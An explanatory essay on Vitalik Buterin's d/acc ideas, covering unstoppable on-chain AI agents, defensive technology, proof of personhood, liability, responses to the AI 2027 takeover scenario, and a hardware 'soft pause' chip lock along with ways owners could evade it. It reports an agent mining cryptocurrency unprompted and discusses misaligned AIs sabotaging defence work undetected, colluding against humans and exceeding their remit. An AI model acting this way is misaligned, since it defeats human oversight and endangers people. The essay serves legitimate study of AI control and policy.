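People who build on-chain agents have a serious reason to keep owners from controlling them. If the owner can change an agent's instructions or take its money, everyone who deals with the agent has to trust the owner. In a game like Freysa, a dishonest developer could change the rule halfway through or take the prize money. Investors with savings in a fund run by an agent face the same problem and have more at stake.

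Xu proposes keeping the agent and its keys in protected hardware. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers do this. Customers can then inspect the program and no longer need to rely on the owner's honesty, though they must trust the chip maker. Developers may also benefit. Qu and colleagues point out that platforms can suspend an agent's accounts or change their terms, so an agent that depends on no single platform may be a safer investment.

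Xu goes further and wants agents to become economic peers of humans. He argues that people couldn't approve every action of millions of agents, and that agents will remain mere tools as long as they need human intermediaries. The first point is a good argument for automatic spending limits, but an agent can have those and still have an owner. The second assumes there is something wrong with being a tool.

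He also suggests that agents without assets could use their reputation as collateral for loans, since defaulting would damage it. On the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, a new reputation typically costs less than six cents, so no sensible lender would accept one as collateral.

Preventing a dishonest owner from changing an agent also prevents an honest owner from fixing a bug. Protected hardware guarantees that the agent runs the published program, but that program may not do what its developer intended, as with The DAO. One compromise is to allow changes only after a public delay or with several people's agreement. A delay would give customers time to leave, and under either rule somebody could still repair the agent. For most purposes this seems better than an agent that nobody can change, but customers would again have to trust the people who can change it.

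### Buterin's objection

Buterin replied to Wen on 19 February in a post that began "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces part of it. He wrote that "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing", meaning roughly that an AI acting for longer without human correction will drift further from what people want. He thought the result at present was "slop" that solved nobody's problems, and that once AI became truly dangerous, the same approach would maximize the risk of an irreversible outcome that even Wen would regret.

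Buterin's complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic was separate. He accused Wen of encouraging people to ignore centralized trust assumptions, a habit he said Ethereum was "at war with". A developer could address this complaint by running an open-weight model on independent computers instead, but the agent would then be harder to stop, which would worsen his main worry.

EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes Vitalik Buterin as saying that "The point of ethereum is to set us free", where "us" means people. On this view, minimizing trust is a way to protect humans from those who hold power over them, not a reason to make software independent of humans. Not everyone who builds on Ethereum agrees, and the network applies the same rules to accounts controlled by humans and accounts controlled by software.

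### Who can stop an agent, and who answers for it

Marino and Juels ask what happens if an agent told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They identify three sources of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

Autonomy means that no bank can step in to protect the agent's victims. A smart contract could keep taking people's money after somebody had switched off the agent that wrote it, and nobody could reverse the payments. Anonymity means that investigators might never find out which agent wrote the contract, or even that an AI did, so the agent could start other schemes. Automaticity means that a contract can guarantee payment once work is done, so the agent could hire people who would otherwise never trust it, including for crimes. Those people might not know they were working for an AI.

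Criminals already use blockchains in all these ways, but Marino and Juels argue that agents add new dangers because they can operate on a much larger scale and may cause harm that no human intended. They want evaluators to treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, since money can buy computing power and much else. Keeping agents away from cryptocurrency may also be difficult. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba found one of their own agents mining it without being told to.

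They admit that blockchains aren't quite as unstoppable as their argument suggests. Exchanges can identify customers who swap coins for ordinary money, and Ethereum's users once undid a theft. The issuers of coins such as USDC can freeze accounts, which matters here because most x402 payments are in USDC. But exchanges and coin issuers are trusted third parties, which Bitcoin's inventor wanted to do without. The more an agent's builders avoid them, the fewer people could stop the agent.

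Marino and Juels propose spending limits, payments that need a human signature, reversible transactions and contracts with an off switch. These would help with agents whose builders want to be careful, but a fraudster wouldn't include an off switch, and presumably neither would a misaligned agent writing its own contracts. Marino and Juels also suggest that exchanges and wallet companies watch for suspicious activity by agents, which would cover some of the people who ignore the other measures.

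Compensating victims is a separate problem. The law currently holds developers or operators responsible for what AI software does. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. But if an agent has been changing its own code and making copies for years, it may be very hard to connect the harm it causes to anything its developer did. Gong would avoid this by giving agents only "bounded autonomy", under which a person or institution remains legally responsible and each agent keeps records showing that it stayed within its instructions. That is sensible for banks, but it can't be applied to an agent whose developer has vanished.

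Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality, rather like a company's. Victims could sue the agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance. But people could then launch harmful agents and shift the blame to the software. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts seize the agent's funds but also hold anyone who helped deploy it or profits from it partly liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. This liability is more important than the power to seize funds, because courts can't easily seize bitcoin or ether without the key, and an agent that has spent its money has nothing to pay with, which is also the weakness of deposits.

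How easily courts could find those people depends partly on who receives the agent's earnings. Some developers may share a wallet with their agents or have the agents send them part of the profit, and investigators could then follow the money towards a person. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear first because they are profitable. If an anonymous developer releases an agent as an experiment and lets it keep everything it earns, there may be no payments to trace back to the developer.

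## Defensive technology as an alternative to central control

Spending limits and lawsuits won't stop everyone who might release a dangerous AI agent or use one to attack people, so Buterin wants to make people harder to attack. He set out this approach, which he calls d/acc, in a November 2023 essay, a month after Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but treats AI as an exception, because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and might even kill them all. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the researcher Nielsen (2023) thought the essay brought together many ideas usually seen as in tension.

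### Why he rejects both extremes

*d/acc* (2025) includes Buterin's answer to effective accelerationists such as Verdon. He argues that spreading powerful technology widely may prevent one group from ruling everyone, but doesn't help if the technology makes attacks easy. People would then face a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who never gave up power. He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Ethereum's developers tried to stop any single program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could respond.

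He is just as wary of a company, government or international body that would keep everyone safe by controlling AI. Past rulers couldn't watch everybody, and they depended on soldiers who might refuse orders. AI surveillance and robot armies could remove both limits. The controlling body may also make bad decisions in secret. In 2023 he gave the example of OpenAI's board, which had just tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and wouldn't explain why.

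Buterin also ran nine polls across three online platforms, asking people to choose between delaying advanced AI by ten years and letting one group have it ten years before anyone else. A majority preferred delay in every poll, whichever group he named. The polls were small and presumably reached mostly his own followers, so they are weak evidence about the wider public.

Buterin's alternative is to make defence so easy that people don't need a protector. He points to Switzerland, which is hard to invade but easy to trade with. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes a similar idea called "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety without taking away individual freedom. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A program that finds security flaws, for instance, helps whichever side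 uses it first.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides physical threats into large ones, such as wars and broken supply chains, and small ones, such as germs. He divides digital threats by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with cases where everyone agrees, such as a thief emptying a wallet, and information defence deals with harder cases, such as disputed news.

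| Kind of defence | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet | Keeps people connected when a war destroys cables and phone masts |
| Biological | Filtering indoor air | Removes viruses even if nobody has identified them yet |
| Cyber | Sandboxing in web browsers | Stops a website's code from reading the files on a computer |
| Information | Proof of personhood | Stops one person from posing as thousands |

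Not all defensive technologies avoid concentrating power. Starlink, Buterin's example of satellite internet, helped keep Ukraine online but belongs to one company, SpaceX. Air filters come closer to what he wants, because many firms can make them and they protect even people who don't know about the threat. Balvi, a fund that grew out of the Shiba Inu windfall, pays for work on airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source.

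### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Buterin's favourite information defence is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on X if users who normally disagree about politics find the correction helpful. But someone with ten thousand accounts could pose as users from every political camp. Proof of personhood would prevent this by allowing only humans to register a key, and only one each, ideally without revealing anyone's identity.

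Buterin compared the main methods in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). On Circles, existing members vouch for new ones. Proof of Humanity asks for a video, a deposit and one member's support, and anyone who suspects a fake can take the case to a Kleros jury. Worldcoin, a project that Altman co-founded and that now goes by the name World, scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb:

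1. The user's phone creates a private key and shows the Orb the matching public key.
2. The Orb checks that the user is a real human and turns the pattern of the iris into a short code.
3. If the database contains no similar code, the Orb approves the new one and the user's public key joins the list.
4. When a website asks, the phone gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key for some public key on the list, without revealing which.

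Someone who later scans the user's eye can learn that the user has joined, but not what the user has done online. But whoever makes the Orbs could secretly add any number of imaginary people. World's users therefore avoid relying on a government registry but have to trust a manufacturer, as with protected chips.

People can also sell their identities. Buterin thought many would scan their eyes for $30 and let a stranger keep the key. If sellers can cancel an identity by registering again, buyers have less reason to pay, but a person could still rent one out for a single vote. Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019 with one vote per person, kept out bots, but organizers soon paid verified humans for control of their accounts. In May 2022, the project moved away from strict equality between members.

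*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) is a similar proposal from a group closer to mainstream AI safety. The group included OpenAI and Microsoft staff, academics, and Lazzarin of Andreessen Horowitz, who later moderated Buterin's debate with Verdon. An issuer such as a tax office would give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder would use a different pseudonym on each website, and the websites and the issuer couldn't link these pseudonyms even if they pooled their records. If a forum banned someone, that person couldn't return with the same credential.

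Blockchain projects often aim for one identity per human worldwide, because they plan to hand out money or votes. Adler and colleagues ask only that each issuer give a person no more than one credential. If a website accepts five issuers, someone who qualifies with all five can open five accounts, which would be tolerable on a forum but not in an election. The benefit of having several issuers is that people can choose one they trust, and a single issuer has less power to shut them out of online life.

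| Method | Who could let in fake people | What joining reveals | What a newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Well-connected members | Who knows whom | A friend who is already a member |
| Video from a phone | Anyone who can fake a convincing video | The newcomer's face | A smartphone, and sometimes a deposit |
| Orb | A dishonest or hacked manufacturer | Whether a given person has joined | An Orb nearby |
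| Personhood credential | A dishonest or careless issuer | The newcomer's identity, but only to the issuer | An issuer that accepts them |

In 2023 Buterin expected AI fakes to defeat methods based on ordinary phones within another year or two. He wanted to combine the approaches, starting with eye scans and relying more on personal connections later. DL News reported that he still hoped for this as World expanded into American cities and regulators in several countries worried about its effect on privacy.

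Personhood credentials assume that AI can't pass for a human in person or break strong cryptography. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 make the second assumption less safe, though issuers could use hash-based proofs. The credentials also can't show who wrote a message. Holders could lend theirs to an AI agent, so Adler and colleagues want them to reauthenticate periodically. These systems are useful against large numbers of fake accounts, but they don't stop a single, very persuasive AI from speaking through a real person's account.

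### Who should pay for the damage

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his defensive technology programme would take too long. They argued that if AI matched humans within three years and far surpassed them three years later, nobody could refit the world's buildings and replace its insecure software in time. Someone would therefore also have to slow dangerous AI work. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay, and in *d/acc* he considered which regulations he could support.

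He thought most rules were too closely tied to current technology. For example, California's failed bill SB-1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also considers armed forces, which such rules usually exempt, the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Liability lets people sue whoever caused them harm, and courts can apply it to technology that no legislator foresaw, though it doesn't solve the military problem either. Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI does. If they had to pay for its mistakes, they would want tools they could direct closely and would avoid agents that run by themselves. Many users couldn't pay for a disaster, so he would also accept extending liability to companies that develop AI or offer it as a service.

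His most original suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI broke into a university's computers and used them to attack a power grid, the university would owe some of the damages even though it was also a victim. Everyone who runs powerful computers or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure them, whether or not they use AI.

Holding system owners liable would be hard on a hospital that can't afford to replace old software, or on an owner whose systems had a flaw nobody knew about. A court could limit liability to owners who were careless, though that would weaken the incentive to go beyond normal practice. Buterin himself warns against putting liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits would drive out small innovators.

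Liability shares the main weakness of deposits, which is that people can lose only what they have. It also works through courts, so Buterin relies on an institution to make people adopt defences that need less trust. If he became convinced the world needed something stronger than liability, he would support a "soft pause" in the use of large-scale AI hardware.

### The reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027*. In its darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain races China and wrongly believes its AI is aligned. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the economy. It quietly infects almost everyone with engineered germs, activates the germs with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin wrote a reply in July, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own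 comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he didn't dispute its dates. He objected that one side gets superhuman technology while everyone else's defences hardly change. Medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029, so he thought people would also be able to protect their buildings against germs by then.

He estimated that better indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut it by a factor of 18. Without immunity or precautions, someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so this would be just about enough to stop measles.

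The estimate depends heavily on how many people adopt the measures. If half of all infections happened in places without better air, the fourfold reduction from cleaner air would shrink to 1.6-fold, and the total reduction to about sevenfold. A measles patient would still infect about two others, and the outbreak would grow. An AI could also design a disease worse than measles. Buterin grants that a biological war with an AI would be terrible, but an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

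He is more confident about software, where he expects defenders to win eventually. Once strong bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can use it with formal verification before they release a program, leaving attackers no serious bugs to find. He cited a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he took that trend from an AI-generated survey, so it is weak evidence.

He wants people to have a personal AI that is loyal to them and protects them from manipulation. This AI could be somewhat weaker than the one trying to persuade them, because the person and their AI would be working together. Politicians, officials and key programmers would need this help most if time were short.

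Buterin concluded that helping one well-meaning company win the race may be a mistake, because nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agreed that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He thought the most powerful AIs would have to be trustworthy even if people could protect themselves against weaker ones.

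Other readers doubted that people would build the defences. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk users out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research or invest heavily in defences. Another commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare. Buterin's best answer is probably that air filters in public buildings protect everyone inside, including those who didn't prepare.

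### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software is a good test of whether defence can keep pace, because AI models already find many flaws and people record which ones attackers exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but because the total had more than doubled, the number exploited must have roughly doubled too, to about 1,400.

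At least in some places, maintainers fix software flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but had no recorded fix. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, nearly four-fifths of the flaws would remain unfixed.

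An AI can report hundreds of flaws in the time a volunteer takes to confirm one, repair it and check that nothing else has broken. Users then have to install the new version. AI can help with repairs, but in OpenAI and Paradigm's smart contract tests it was worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them.

Microsoft has done better. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that the company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send updates straight to customers. This is awkward for d/acc, because the defender that kept up best was a large, centralized company. Small open-source projects would need money and staff to keep up as well, and Buterin has long wanted better ways to fund such shared work.

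These figures don't refute his long-term prediction, which concerns programs that developers check thoroughly before release. Most of the backlog is presumably in older code. But the transition is going badly for the people who maintain that code. Attackers with similar models can find the same flaws, and a dangerous AI could exploit them before the maintainers catch up.

### When one AI is far ahead

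The hardest problem for d/acc is that an AI well ahead of all others may never face independent defenders of similar ability. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs do most of the world's research, so people would be asking those same AIs to invent the defences. The LessWrong user abramdemski pointed out the AIs could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor versions. Kokotajlo thought they could do this undetected by making a show of many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. He also expected the leading companies to buy up their rivals or drive them out of business, leaving nobody to build the loyal personal AIs that Buterin wants.

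Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how such a lead could arise. He said that if all AIs improve at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their abilities stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose two companies are on the same path, six months apart. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader will have doubled four times after eleven and a quarter months. The follower won't yet have doubled once, so the leader will be more than eight times as capable.

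Tom Davidson, another commenter, replied that ability isn't the only thing that matters. Factories, robots and weapons take years to build, so a company six months behind might still have time to put up defences. He also suggested a test for sabotage, in which human experts and the AI separately list the fifty most promising defences. If the AI left out a good idea that the humans had found, its developers would have reason to suspect sabotage. The test might catch clumsy sabotage, but it wouldn't show whether the AI was withholding defences that no human had thought of. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission proved.

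Having several leading AIs wouldn't necessarily help either. Lukas Finnveden warned that if all of them were misaligned, they might cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might prefer to inform on the others for a reward, since humans can offer deals backed by law. Finnveden liked the idea but doubted that humans would offer enough.

Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. He therefore wants capable AI to spread, though he doesn't think publishing a model's weights justifies pushing the frontier forward faster. Spreading capable AI also gives attackers the same models, and defenders have so far been slow to fix the flaws those models find.

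Buterin's case is strongest for defences that people install early and that don't depend on help from the newest AI. Air filters in a building and software without exploitable flaws keep working no matter who has the most advanced AI. A far more capable attacker might still find a way round them, just as unreleased models found the weaknesses behind the December warning about cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about those weaknesses, but a misaligned AI would have no reason to do so. Buterin thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, because people would have more time to prepare.

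## A hardware pause that no single authority controls

Buterin designed his soft pause to gain some of that time. In *d/acc* he described a lock on industrial AI chips that could cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The chips would run normally unless nearly superintelligent AI systems began to risk catastrophe. He thinks a year of treating AI as an emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

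Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, when US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* that Buterin thought it would be better to be able to cut computing power by 90 to 99%. A construction ban would leave existing chips running, including those training the most advanced models. With the lock, companies could build as much as they liked, but the world could switch off most of their computing power.

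### How the lock would work

Each industrial AI chip would carry a small trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties.

The bodies might sign a message such as "AI chips may run in week 23". The message names no chip, owner or country, so the same signatures work in every data centre. A signer who wanted its own country's army to keep using AI chips during a pause would have to let everyone else use them too. Buterin contrasts this with a shutdown enforced only by law, in which a government could order companies to switch off their machines but exempt its armed forces.

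If all three bodies agreed to favour one company, they could still give it each week's signatures privately, leaving everyone else's chips idle. This is presumably why Buterin suggests that the lock could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, where anyone can copy them.

Every lock also needs a clock that the chip's owner can't change, or the owner could reuse last month's signatures. Counting the hours a chip has run wouldn't be enough, because a company could leave chips in a warehouse for a year, save the 52 sets of signatures it hadn't used, and run the chips on those throughout a year-long pause. Devices usually make sure a message is fresh by sending the signer a random number to include in the reply, but each signature would then work on only one chip, and the signers could again choose which chips to favour.

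### If a signer refuses, or somebody takes it over

If the chips need all three signatures to keep running, any one signer can stop them by refusing to sign, which makes it hard to keep them running despite a warning. The table compares this with a rule that requires any two signatures.

| What happens | All three must sign | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One body refuses to sign | All chips stop | Chips keep running |
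| A government captures one body and wants chips to run during a pause | Chips stay off unless both other bodies sign | Chips run if one other body signs |
| A thief steals one body's key and signs in its name | Either of the other two can still stop the chips | The other two must both refuse to stop the chips |
| Thieves steal two keys | The third body can still stop the chips | Chips run whatever the third body does |
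| One body loses its key | All chips stop until somebody replaces it | Chips keep running |

Requiring all three signatures, as Buterin proposes, would cause more accidental shutdowns than requiring any two. Suppose each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign in any week, because of a broken computer or a budget dispute, and the failures are independent. If all three must sign, the world's industrial AI chips would stop about three times every two years. If two are enough, they would stop about once every 65 years, but a government that wanted to prevent a pause would have to win over only two bodies.

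A single veto also lets one body, or whoever controls it, blackmail everyone. A country with few AI chips could threaten to stop the world's supply and lose little itself. The bodies might settle this by diplomacy, but the cryptography provides no way to distinguish an honest refusal from extortion.

Replacing keys is another problem, because every lock has to store the three bodies' public keys. If a body loses its private key or ceases to exist, somebody needs the power to install a new public key on millions of chips, and anyone who can replace one key can probably replace all three. If nobody has that power, losing one key would shut the chips down permanently. Replacing a broken signature method would require the same power, so the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 are a reason to use hash-based signatures from the start.

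### Who could get round it

The all-or-nothing rule applies only to chips that have the lock. A chip maker could secretly supply its own government with chips that lack it, which would keep running during any pause, or build in a hidden way to switch the lock off. Because the lock is in the hardware, a government can't exempt a favoured user just by changing a rule, and Buterin expects random inspections to catch cheating. But inspectors would need access to military sites, where governments are least willing to admit them.

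The companies that install and run the chips physically hold them, as they do the protected chips that sign for a model's work. A company could try to cut out the lock, feed it a false date, or bribe a technician to install a fake one. The pause would give it a year or two to try, while most of its competitors' chips were switched off.

The pause could fall short even if most chips with locks stopped. Suppose these chips provide 95% of the world's AI computing power. If all of them stop, 5% of that power remains. If one in ten keeps running, 14.5% remains, and the pause misses even the lower end of Buterin's target.

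Chips made before the scheme began would have no lock. If the world's computing capacity tripled every year and every new chip had a lock, the old chips would still provide a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. Governments would therefore have to require the lock well before they knew whether they needed it, unless they could find the older chips and switch them off another way.

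Buterin leaves out consumer hardware because he doesn't want spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops. He argues that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the lock to consumers. This seems optimistic, because most phones and laptops are already online every day. Leaving out consumer hardware also limits how long the pause can help, because he expects that laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today. He therefore calls both the lock and liability stopgaps.

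### Location checks and export controls

Mainstream policy researchers have also proposed hardware measures, and Buterin mentions two of them: registering chips and checking where they are. Location checks mainly serve export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers send them through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chips under these controls to have a way of confirming their location.

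In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but making it seem nearer would require copying the chip's secret key to another device or finding a faster route than fibre.

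A location check can reveal smuggling, but not how a chip is being used. It also serves the interests of whichever government runs it. Buterin objects that export controls assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". He is more worried by a proposal from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to gain a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its computers. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. He wants any limits to apply equally to everyone, though he admits this would be hard to organize.

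### Hardware that enforces more detailed rules

In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more precise tool called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would have a second processor that checks whether the owner's use of the chip follows agreed rules. A sealed case would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. Anyone could inspect the design, and the rules could change over time.

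One rule might limit how many operations any group of chips could perform on a single training run without a licence. Regulators could then stop a dangerous training run while a hospital's AI system kept working. Buterin's lock would stop both, so officials might put off using it until it was too late.

On the other hand, detailed rules make favouritism easy again, since an exemption for an army would be just one more rule. Requiring several governments to sign every change would help, but they could still trade exemptions with each other. Monitoring is also much harder than what Buterin's lock does. The lock only has to check three signatures and a date, while the monitoring processor has to recognize a training run that somebody has disguised or divided between several sites. That requires more complicated hardware and software, which gives attackers more potential flaws to exploit.

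### Checking that governments keep an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, spreads trust across six largely independent methods that governments could use to check on each other. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six, so no single method has to be perfect.

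Buterin's lock lacks this redundancy because one technical flaw could let owners bypass all three signers. The two approaches would work well together, since a whistleblower might reveal that a chip factory was making unlocked chips for the army. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology. Cryptography can't replace inspectors soon, because proving how a company trained a large model is still far too slow. Training spread across many small sites would also give inspectors more places to search.

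These methods help governments keep an agreement they have already made. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says that preparing verification technology that could enforce a treaty would help bring about a global pause. Buterin's scheme also needs an agreement, because governments would have to choose the three bodies, require the locks and accept inspections. But they would not need a second agreement in an emergency, because a single body could start the pause.

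### The July letter

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means of controlling how fast AI development becomes automated. They thought the companies could be close to automating AI research and might need a way to slow down, because progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported that the number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

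The signatories wanted the option of buying time, which is also how Buterin presents his lock. They didn't ask for a pause or name a particular tool. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

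The soft pause fits this problem well, because no company would have to stop before its rivals. The letter gives the US government a much larger role than Buterin would probably like, though he has no better account of who would start the scheme. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording. Companies that help write the rules may favour ones that suit them, but they also know better than anyone how their chips work and how somebody might evade a limit.

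### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November with five principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training.

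The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

If each generation of models takes 120 days to build and must then wait before helping to build the next, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, while a 14-day wait would lengthen it only to 134. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Anthropic's own wait is therefore a modest sacrifice, though it gives the company practice in keeping such a rule.

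Amodei relies on human evaluators rather than a hardware lock like Buterin's. An evaluator with an employee's access can read internal plans, question staff and notice that a safety test was too easy, none of which a chip can do. But evaluators can be misled or pressured, and a company's cooperation lasts only as long as the law or its managers require. American evaluators would have no power over a laboratory in China. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

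In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, objects that Amodei says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a deal with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

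His argument also counts against the soft pause. Buterin's lock would give researchers a year or two, and Lifland doesn't believe they are that close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Buterin can reply that he also wants the time for building defences, but a year or two is short for that too. The three bodies would also come under enormous pressure to switch the chips back on.

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who would decide | Main weakness |
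|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Smuggling of chips | The exporting government | They don't reveal how anyone uses the chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Particular uses of chips | Whoever can change the rules | Complicated hardware, and room for exemptions |
| Verified international agreements | Secret cheating by governments | The governments that sign | Rivals have to reach an agreement first |
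| Amodei's plan | Risky training and very rapid self-improvement | A national government | Little power over foreign laboratories |
| Soft pause | Nearly all industrial AI computing | Three international bodies | Harmless uses stop too, and chips without locks keep running |

### Splitting a model between countries

The soft pause applies equally to all large models, but in late November 2026 Buterin suggested a way to control a single one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions, so that no one organization could easily control all of them. The article doesn't explain how the parts would work together, but there are two obvious ways.

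The simpler way is to divide the model by layers. A model processes each token in a series of layers, so one country could hold the first third, another the second and another the last. Each would pass its results to the next, much as Pluralis Research already splits models between machines. Any of the three countries could stop the model by switching off its part.

This would be slow for a single user. If the three sites were on different continents and a full circuit measured 30,000 kilometres, signal travel alone would take about 0.15 seconds per token, so a 2,000-token reply would take at least five minutes. The sites could work on many replies at once, so the sandbox might suit scientific research better than conversation. The delay could also help by giving people more time to notice what an AI agent was doing.

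A country that held a third of the layers would still know a third of the model, and might be able to train replacements for the rest at less than the cost of starting again. Secret sharing, the other method, avoids this. To hide a weight of 7, for example, one country could hold the random number 52 and another could hold 55. The last two digits of their sum, 107, give the weight, but neither country can learn anything about it from its own number. Running a large model on weights split this way requires constant communication between the sites, however, and over long distances it would be far slower than dividing the layers.

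Neither method helps if the company that trained the model secretly keeps a full copy. Nobody can prove they have deleted a file, so the countries would need to split the model from the start of training or keep inspectors at the company throughout. Users could also collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate it, as with any model they can question at length.

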